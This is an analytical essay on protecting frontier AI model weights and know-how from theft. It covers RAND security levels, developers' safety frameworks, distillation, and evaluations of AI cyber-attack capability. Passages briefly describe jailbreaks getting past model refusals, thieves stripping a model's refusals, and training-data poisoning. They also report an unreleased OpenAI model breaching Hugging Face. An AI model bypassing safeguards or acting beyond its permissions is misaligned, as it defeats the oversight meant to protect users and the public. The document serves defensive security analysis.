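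The calculation fails if the layers share a weakness. Two layers might run on the same operating system or be controlled by the same administrator. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker has something that defeats every layer at once, the risk can't fall below 5% however many layers the developer adds. Eight defences with no common supplier, software or administrator are much harder to find than two, which is one reason to be sceptical of a developer that only counts its security products.

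### Why one gap can undo the rest

The levels are cumulative because RAND's ranking of attackers is cumulative. The benchmark for SL4, for example, begins by requiring everything in SL1 to SL3. The advanced measures also depend on the basic ones. A developer can't limit the data that leaves its weight servers until it knows which servers hold the weights.

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Suppose the main copy of the weights is behind eight independent layers, but a researcher once saved a checkpoint on a test server and forgot about it. An attacker who finds the checkpoint doesn't have to defeat any of the layers. If the chance of theft is 1% for the main copy and 30% for the forgotten one, the total chance is about 31%. If the developer spends heavily to cut the risk to the main copy to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 30%.

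RAND gives several real cases of this kind, including two in which security around the main database didn't protect the data because copies were stored elsewhere. Attackers got data about Uber's users from backups in a less secure part of its systems. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving members of the armed forces.

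The same reasoning applies across RAND's categories of attack. Perfect software won't stop a bribed engineer, and loyal staff won't stop someone from tampering with a chip before delivery. Averaging a developer's scores across categories would therefore be misleading. A developer with SL4 hardware but SL2 protection against insiders is still exposed to OC3 attackers, which include insiders.

RAND generally advises developers to have mature versions of one level's measures before they invest in the next level. It makes an exception for developers that have to climb several levels within a few years, and advises them to start the slowest measures early and work on them in parallel. A developer that does this still doesn't get credit for SL4 while its SL4 facility is half-built.

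### Disputes over the top levels

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over details at SL3, where some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed much more deeply over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

SL3 would be enough only if states turned out to be much less capable than RAND's experts' scores imply, or much less interested in attacking. It offers some protection against states, because its restrictions on insiders apply to a planted agent as well as to a disgruntled employee. But SL3 relies heavily on software to enforce those restrictions, and RAND's experts gave OC5 the highest score for access to zero-days at scale. An attacker who uses a zero-day to take over the software can remove the restrictions.

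History supports the pessimists, since even organisations that invest heavily in security have suffered severe breaches. RAND partly concedes this by defining SL5 cautiously. But a defence that eventually fails can still be worth having. A model that takes a state three years to steal is much less valuable to it than one that takes three weeks, because newer models will have overtaken it by then. The stronger claim, that no defence would even slow such an operation, is much harder to believe when the file is several terabytes.

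The experts agreed more on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which ones mattered most. RAND's work is therefore little help to a developer that can implement only half of the SL4 list and has to choose which half. Listed measures can also be contentious. For example, SL3 includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, but RAND reports that many experts believe they don't work.

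Experts overwhelmingly agreed on two points. Many independently stressed the need for modern, well-run basic infrastructure, without which a security team can't see or control what happens on its own systems. They also saw confidential computing as the most promising next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for production use in 2024.

### How many people may reach the weights

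Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer sharply reduces the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a cap on output, up to 50 to work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and up to 20 to make copies.

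Dean's guess, mentioned earlier, was that 0.5% of staff with access to a developer's secrets are leaking them. If that is right and each person's chance of being a leaker is independent, the chance of at least one leaker is over 99% among 1,000 people, 39% among 100 and about 10% among 20. Giving fewer people access reduces the risk a great deal, but even 20 are too many if any one of them can steal the file alone.

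The developer can reduce the risk further by requiring several people to approve each copy, as RAND does. If stealing the weights takes two dishonest people, the chance that a group of 20 includes two is under 0.5%. The true figure is probably higher, because an agency that recruits one insider may well look for a second. The calculation still supports RAND's view that restricted interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity, because giving 100 people access through an interface that prevents copying may be safer than letting 20 people copy the weights.

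### How far to limit outputs

RAND reports a heated debate over output limits, which cap the amount of data that can leave any system with access to the weights. Supporters thought the limits would be extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work. Critics thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

RAND's example for SL4 limits the data leaving a protected setup each year to 5% of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, this is 100 gigabytes a year, or about three kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the setup could produce about 800 tokens a second, enough for eight customers receiving 100 each. RAND also advises developers to set such limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief may be able to compress them or use only a part. That would reduce the output to at most about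 80 tokens a second, too few for even one such customer.

If the developer divided its service into many small setups, each with its own cap, an attacker who controlled 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each and have all of it within a year. The critics therefore have a strong case for a popular public service. A tight cap looks much more practical for a research cluster with a few dozen users, and the two camps may partly have had different systems in mind.

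For researchers who run their own code on the weights at SL3, RAND suggests capping the total data taken out each year at less than 1% of the size of the weights. It also suggests that up to 50 accounts could each take out one gigabyte a month. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than a whole model of a trillion weights compressed to four bits each. Stealing that model wouldn't be easy, because an attacker would have to control all 50 accounts for ten months, but anyone who sets such a cap should check the total as well as each person's share.

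### What the scale leaves out

The levels measure how well a developer protects the confidentiality of its weights. They don't measure protection against sabotage, although some safeguards help with both. At SL3, for example, the developer regularly compares its security software with a trusted copy to detect tampering, and RAND notes that the developer could extend this check to other systems. The levels also don't measure availability, or whether the service stays up. Confidentiality and availability conflict at SL5, where the developer accepts longer breakdowns to protect the weights.

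RAND's scale also leaves out most misuse by paying customers and what the developer should do after a theft. Covering those risks takes separate requirements, and a high level on the scale is no evidence that the developer has met them. The scale doesn't cover protecting training data, source code or know-how either, though RAND has since looked at know-how.

### Levels for know-how

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's extension of the scale to algorithmic insights. It has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five categories of attacker. Each level adds measures to those for weights at the same level.

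Of the 44 attack vectors on their list, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 as inherited from the earlier study. The match is loose, since the new list includes seduction and front companies but no longer has separate entries for distillation or access to zero-days at scale. The six vectors they added are:

- former employees who take what they know elsewhere
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation
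- surveillance from outside the developer's premises
- surveillance from inside them
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

Most of these exploit the fact that people can see, remember and talk about an idea. At SL2 a developer can ban the weights from laptops, but it can't do the same with insights, which are in code, slides, chat messages and researchers' heads. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help much either, because a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. More valuable insights don't seem to be much easier or harder to defend.

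The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person or device holds all of it. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the developer creates formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. At ISL4, it encrypts the compartments separately, so that a planted agent can reach only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

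The higher levels also intrude more on employees' lives. ISL4 includes reviews of what staff post on social media, planting false information to trace leaks, and compulsory holidays, because irregularities may surface when someone else takes over the work. At ISL5, researchers can't work on the protected insights remotely, they face travel restrictions, and the developer may provide living quarters on site. These measures seriously hamper a research company, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments prevent.

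Most experts with a background in intelligence considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or cost-effective. The two groups mostly agreed that the measures that hurt productivity would improve security and be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the insights being protected were valuable enough to justify the expense.

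That depends partly on how long an insight stays valuable. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Competitors often find the same methods independently. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may give one for years. To use a stolen insight, a thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

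A developer can reasonably choose different levels for the two assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how. But the two aren't entirely separate, because someone who steals the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

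## Deciding which level a model needs

RAND's levels measure the strength of a defence. To choose one for a model, a developer or regulator has to work out what a thief could do with it, which attackers would want it, what they could get without stealing it, how long the advantage from stealing it would last, and what the protection would cost. Two models of the same file size may need very different protection if only one of them can write exploits for a power company's software.

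Most developers start with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protection. Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as an if-then commitment. If a model could help people make dangerous weapons, for example, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

### From ability to level

The security level should depend on what the model can do without its safeguards, because a thief can train the refusals away. A thief may also get more out of a model than the developer sees in ordinary use. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers therefore give a model extra tools and computing power to estimate what others could build with it. Testers also need a standard for how much harm counts as severe. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if it kills or gravely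 injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Developers measure the danger a model adds against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in about 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from drifting upwards as models improve. But it doesn't show how much a thief would gain from a model that crosses the threshold. Attackers can now download models much better than those of 2023, so a stolen one might add little.

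The people who would use a model may not be the people who could steal it. Google recommends fairly light protection for a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, reasoning in part that the groups it would help most have few resources and are unlikely to manage an OC3-level theft. That reasoning works if the thief wants the model for himself. But a criminal syndicate could steal it to sell, or an angry employee could post it online, and then a group with no hacking skill could download it. If an ability is dangerous no matter who has it, the security level should depend on the most capable attacker who might let the weights spread.

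Some attackers can get what they want without stealing a model. Anthropic used this argument in May 2025 when it narrowed the security standard in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it still maintains. The standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's main worry about weapons was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards in general, was more likely to cause that than theft.

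Jailbreaks still work some of the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's refusals, although OpenAI also has separate systems that look for misuse. An attacker who can get answers this way has less reason to steal the model, but loses access when the developer closes the account or fixes the weakness.

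Suppose a higher security level cuts the chance of theft from q₁ to q₂, a stolen copy does harm worth h each month beyond what the attacker could do without it, and the attacker's advantage lasts T months. As a rough estimate, the higher level is worth having if (q₁ − q₂) × h × T is more than it costs. If SL4 would cut the chance of theft from 40% to 10%, and a stolen copy would do $1 billion of extra harm a month for four months, SL4 is worth up to $1.2 billion. If the advantage lasts a year, SL4 is worth up to $3.6 billion.

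Nobody knows these figures for a real model, but in the formula an error in the duration matters as much as an error in the probability. A developer might also choose too low a level, because it pays for the security while most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Thresholds at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Anthropic and Google use RAND's levels for many of their security targets, while OpenAI has its own High and Critical standards. Google also has an SL2+ level, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks and a team that works on insider risk.

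| Developer and threshold | Security | Attackers in scope | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Individuals and fairly small teams; attackers who use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic; sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| Anthropic: replaces scarce experts in making novel chemical or biological weapons | Recommends roughly SL4; plans at least ASL-3 | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Those bound by a credible safety regime |
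| Anthropic: automates AI research | Recommends roughly SL4; plans ambitious security research | Groups backed by top-tier states; insiders up to the chief executive | Those bound by a credible safety regime |
| Google: gives serious help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation | SL2+ | Insiders; well-resourced non-state groups | States, by implication |
| Google: substantially speeds up AI research | SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, by RAND's definition | Targeted state operations |
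| Google: automates AI research | SL4, if the whole field does the same | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
| OpenAI: High ability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's High standard | Not stated with the threshold | Not stated with the threshold |
| OpenAI: Critical ability in any of these | Unspecified in 2025; development halts until OpenAI specifies it | Not stated with the threshold | Not stated with the threshold |

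Anthropic and Google come closest to agreeing on models that can do AI research by themselves, and both name SL4 for them. Google's reason is that a thief with enough computers could use such a model to quickly reach abilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

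The three companies disagree about how much security a model needs if it can help with cyberattacks. Google recommends SL2+ for a model that gives serious help. OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold in its policy, so a model could be expert at hacking without triggering any of the security levels in its table.

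The promises are also less firm than they look in the table. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and SL4 appears only among the recommendations. The company says it can't commit to these on its own, because if careful developers paused, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

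Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can automate AI research. It also promises to delay them if all the competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it is safe. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether either condition holds.

Google's framework has a similar exception. The company may accept a lower level if its security at least matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Matching others makes sense for a single developer, since better protection for one model achieves little if an equally capable one is easy to steal. But if every developer bases its security on what the others do, they can all stay at a low level.

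OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had just breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger protection and encryption of model weights among the measures OpenAI introduced while developing Astra, another unreleased model. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

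On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It organised those safeguards around the dangers of people misusing the model and the model acting without permission. It didn't say which thieves the model's weights should be protected from. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already asked OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to resist and which it didn't.

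### Targets without measurements

In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

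By the study's standard, a developer should pair each capability threshold with a measurable threshold for its safeguards, including defences against theft. An outsider could then check whether the safeguards were in place when the model reached the capability. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

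The scores are for documents, so they show little about the companies' security, and they predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google. The complaint still applies to much of the newer wording. "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" identifies a kind of attacker but, like RAND's definition, gives no failure rate. A more precise target would be a chance of at most 5% that 20 OC4 operations over two years obtain the weights. Reviewers couldn't measure that directly, but they would at least be arguing about the same claim.

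Anthropic, by contrast, has moved away from listing specific controls for future models, which it says proved too rigid. It now asks developers to make a strong argument that particular attackers won't succeed, which lets them adopt better methods as they appear. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

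### When a free model is four months behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider gap of "less than a year". If a thief can download something similar in four months, with no risk of prison or retaliation, a developer may be wasting money by defending its weights against an intelligence service. Google partly accepts this argument, saying that stronger security has limited benefit when a model's abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker protection.

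A thief's advantage can last longer than the lag, because developers use models internally before releasing them. If a developer releases a model r months after training ends and a free equivalent appears g months after release, a thief who steals the model s months after training ends has an advantage of r + g − s months. If r is three and g is four, a theft on the day training ends gives the thief seven months, a theft on release day gives four, and a theft three months after release gives one. The thief also loses the time it takes to get the model running. A developer therefore has most reason to protect new and unreleased models.

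The average lag can also differ from the lag in the ability that worries people most. Open-weight models might be four months behind in general but a year behind in one kind of weapons research, perhaps because their developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data. A security requirement should be based on the lag in the particular ability that crossed the threshold, and there may be no good public estimate of it.

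A thief can do lasting damage even with a short lead over free models. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a few vetted customers, helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI said that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. Someone who stole a model like this could build a stock of exploits in a few weeks and keep using them after free models caught up.

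The advantage from stealing a model could grow if a rival used it for AI research. If the model doubled the speed of that research, the rival would make eight months of progress in four. It would still be further ahead than without the theft, even once the stolen model was no longer special.

The objection is strongest when the attackers are criminals who want general help from a model that has been on sale for months. It is weak for unreleased models, and for abilities that let a thief stockpile exploits or accumulate research progress. It also gives developers a reason to lower the security level for older models. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, the developer can shift the money spent protecting the older model to protecting the next one.

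### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival could instead copy a model's abilities by distillation, using the answers it gets as a customer to train its own model. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI said in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models. On 30 September OpenAI announced, in a post listed on its *Security* page, that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. According to NDTV, OpenAI said when it released GPT-6 Cyber that it was seeing more attempts to distil its models.

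Distillation can be cheap. At RAND's figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, ten billion tokens of answers, about as much text as 75,000 long books, would cost less than $50,000. Even at ten times that price, they would cost half of an OC3 operation's $1 million budget. The rival also has to pay for training and needs a reasonably good model of its own to start from.

A rival that mainly wants a good commercial product can therefore get much of what it wants without stealing the weights. This weakens the case for expensive weight security if the developer's only aim is to protect its sales. It also means the developer needs separate defences where customers use the model, such as watching for suspicious accounts.

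Distillation is a poorer substitute for stealing the weights when the attacker wants something the developer withholds. The developer's service refuses many dangerous requests, so the attacker can't collect those answers. The attacker also can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use, and the developer can close the attacker's accounts before it finishes. With the weights, the attacker could remove the refusals and ask as many questions as its computers could handle. It could then distil the stolen model into a smaller one that was cheaper to run.

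Restricting access can also make theft more attractive. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, so a foreign company would find it harder to distill than a model anyone can buy. If that company's government wants the model's abilities badly enough, stealing the weights may be its best remaining option. A developer that limits access to a model because it is dangerous should therefore consider whether the weights need a higher security level.

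### What heavy protection costs

Security slows research when it makes people wait for approval, limits the software they can use or stops work altogether. OpenAI's recent safety measures give an idea of how large the slowdown can be, although most of them were meant to control the models rather than prevent theft. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. Anthropic's delay of more than a month, mentioned earlier, was specifically to protect its weights and intellectual property.

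Losing a month matters a lot to a developer that is only four months ahead. A permanent measure that slowed research by 10% would set the developer back another 1.2 months every year. Google repeatedly gives "costs to innovation" as a reason to stay below SL3 for cyberattacks and manipulation, and it accepts major setbacks to innovation only for models that can automate AI research.

The developer can lose its lead through a theft too. Suppose it is four months ahead of a rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If it used one month of the lead to add security that reduced the chance of theft to 10%, its expected lead would be 2.7 months. Without that security, its expected lead would be 4 × (1 − q) months, where q is the chance of theft. The delay is worthwhile if q is above about 33%, even before counting any harm to other people. A developer that expects a state to make several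 attempts is therefore more likely to accept the delay than one that thinks a state is unlikely to try.

Secrecy can also make it harder to notice that a developer is taking too much risk. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information is important for judging the risk but sensitive enough to need tighter access limits, especially as the company grows.

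An outside reviewer may also see only part of a risk report. Anthropic must commission a full external review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out a lot of important material. It must also arrange a review, which may be private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the choice of reviewers, asks for one. In a full review, different reviewers may read different sections, as long as someone reads each one. This limits the damage if a reviewer leaks, but everyone outside the company could miss a problem that shows up only when two sections are read together.

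Protecting weights requires much less secrecy than protecting know-how. A developer can stop an outside reviewer from copying the weights and still tell her what the model can do, how often its safeguards fail and which attackers the company has planned for. Some details of the defences have to stay secret because an attacker could use them. But when a developer cites weight security to justify withholding its test results, the reviewer should ask how those results would help someone steal the weights.

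### One model, two attackers

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks, but can't help with novel weapons. The developer plans to sell a restricted version and give the full one only to vetted security companies. Such cyber ability is already realistic. In tests that OpenAI describes, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

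If the reviewer is considering criminals, the most likely thief is a ransomware gang. The gang could rent chips to run the model and use it to attack hospitals and companies faster than its own staff could. A jailbroken account would give the gang some of the same capability, but less reliably, and vetting would keep it from getting the full version. A free model might match the stolen one four months after the stolen model's release, but by then the gang could have attacked thousands of victims.

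The gang and an employee who might sell it the weights are both OC3 attackers, so the reviewer should ask for SL3. Google's SL2+ is meant for similar attackers but includes fewer measures. It might be enough if a comparable free model already existed. Without one, the developer would be accepting a weaker defence against the people who would use the model for crime. SL4 would be hard to justify if criminals were the only concern, because much of what it adds is meant for attackers with dozens of zero-days and planted agents.

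A rival state could use the model to spy on governments, to prepare attacks on power and water systems, or to find flaws in its own networks. It already has skilled hackers and a stock of zero-days, so the model would mostly let it run more attacks at once rather than give it a wholly new ability. It might also have its own model that is only slightly worse. But it can afford to run an OC4 operation and can store the exploits for years.

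Google argues that automated defence and other adaptation would limit the harm, so it recommends only SL2+ even though it expects states to be interested. How much the harm is limited depends on how fast people fix their software. Suppose a state uses a stolen model to find 600 unknown flaws, and defenders with similar tools find and fix half of the remaining ones every month. After four months the state has about 40 left. If defenders fix only 10% a month, it has about 390. Large software companies may manage something like the faster rate, but the owners of old industrial equipment often can't install updates without shutting it down.

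The reviewer should therefore ask for SL4 if the rival state could plausibly steal the model and important systems will stay unpatched for months. SL3 would be defensible if defenders were likely to fix most of the flaws before the state could use them, or if the state already had a model nearly as good. Because the state has many other ways to break into computers, SL5 would be excessive unless there were signs that this model was one of the state's top few targets.

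A reviewer who takes both attackers seriously has to require the higher level, because the same file is exposed to both. If the developer can't reach SL4 before it finishes training, it can still reduce the value of a theft. It could use the model to find flaws in the most widely used software, report them to the vendors, and delay wider access until the vendors have had time to fix them.

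## How AI changes what attackers can do

States can run attacks that criminal gangs can't, mostly because they have more skilled people and more time. AI models now do some of that skilled work for the price of the computing. In December 2026, British government testers reported that an OpenAI model had taken control of a hardened simulated company network at a median cost of $168 a run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). An amateur in RAND's lowest category has a budget of $1,000, enough for five such runs. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, so OpenAI's public service would probably refuse to carry out the same attack. Even so, RAND's feasibility scores date from 2024, and they become less accurate as this kind of work gets cheaper.

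RAND's categories describe an attacker's resources, so a gang that rents AI models is still OC3, even though some of its methods become more likely to succeed. A reviewer can raise the gang's scores for those methods or treat the gang as OC4, but doing both would count the same change twice. Raising individual scores is more accurate, because AI helps a lot with some methods and hardly at all with others.

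RAND's lists of measures also become outdated. SL3 still means a system that can likely stop an OC3 attack, but a developer that implements every measure on the 2024 list may no longer be able to stop one. A security requirement should therefore name the list of measures, the attacker the developer must show it can likely stop, and the date for which it must show this.

### Which attacks gain most

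*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research papers and incident reports to see which types of attack AI was already helping. It rated each type on a four-step scale, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. Attacks on people got the top rating. The review cites increases of 135% in social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and 260% in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT, although AI may have caused only part of the rise. Most AI-driven attacks on software had happened only in research settings.

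Chris Meserole told the US Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools) to scout targets, break in, move through networks and take data (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Unsophisticated criminals were selling ransomware written by AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks have also recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

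Nobody has updated RAND's scores to account for these tools, so the table gives only a rough judgement of how much AI helps in each of RAND's nine categories of attack.

| Category | Help from AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Large | Models find unknown flaws and write working exploits |
| Compromising credentials | Large | Models write convincing messages, imitate voices and help guess passwords |
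| Undermining access control | Large | Models can study login systems and build tools to defeat them |
| Bypassing the main security system | Moderate | Agents can search quickly for forgotten copies and open connections |
| Attacks specific to AI | Moderate, uncertain | Models can test huge numbers of inputs against another model |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Small | The attacker still has to tap the line, and then break the encryption |
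| Supply chain | Large for software, small for hardware | A supplier's code has flaws too, but someone has to tamper with a chip by hand |
| Human intelligence | Mixed | Models help with the approach but can't build years of trust |
| Physical access | Small | Someone has to enter the building |

An intelligence agency could use AI to pick out employees with debts and draft the first message to each. The agency would still need an officer to win the employee's trust and deliver the money. AI could also help a planted agent pass a remote job interview, but she would have to do the job for months before anyone trusted her with the weights.

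RAND's score for access to many zero-days at once probably needs revising most. RAND gave criminal syndicates a 2 and the most capable states a 5. A syndicate with a model as good at finding flaws as GPT-6 Cyber would attack software much like a state, but it still couldn't plant a spy or intercept a shipment of chips.

### How fast the ability grows

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a reliability of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a small test system.

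In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. Two models that AISI tested soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

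AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't measure how much further its abilities go. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable over time, so the test understates what a well-funded attacker could do.

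The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using 291 tasks and ten security professionals. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon at 50% reliability rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. AISI puts the doubling time for general software tasks at 4.2 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that developed the method Lyptus used. The three estimates are close, but they support one another less than independent measurements would, because they come from similar methods and many of the same models.

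Meserole, who heads an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told Congress that the newest models were on trend. His main example was a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. This shows general coding ability was fairly predictable, which is consistent with AISI's finding that the same generation of models beat the trend on cyber tasks. Those tasks matter more to a developer's security staff.

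How much a longer horizon raises the chance of theft depends on how much work each route to the weights takes. Doubling the horizon from four hours to eight makes little difference if every route takes weeks, but it matters a great deal if one takes six hours.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. Over ten attempts it averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

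| Range | Tested by AISI | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
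| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The dates are those of AISI's announcements. In the first two ranges, the model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Zero Energy, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI spent five months building it to simulate a company doing sensitive research. The model has to recover the scrambled form of the research network administrator's password. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design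 without finding a complete path to the goal, and that AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and that the software lacked recent updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models still had no login credentials. The result is therefore strong evidence about what a model can do once it has a foothold,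 but weak evidence about whether it can get one.

A test on real products fills part of that gap. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra found zero-days in widely used software, including one in a database system that let it run commands on the server. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

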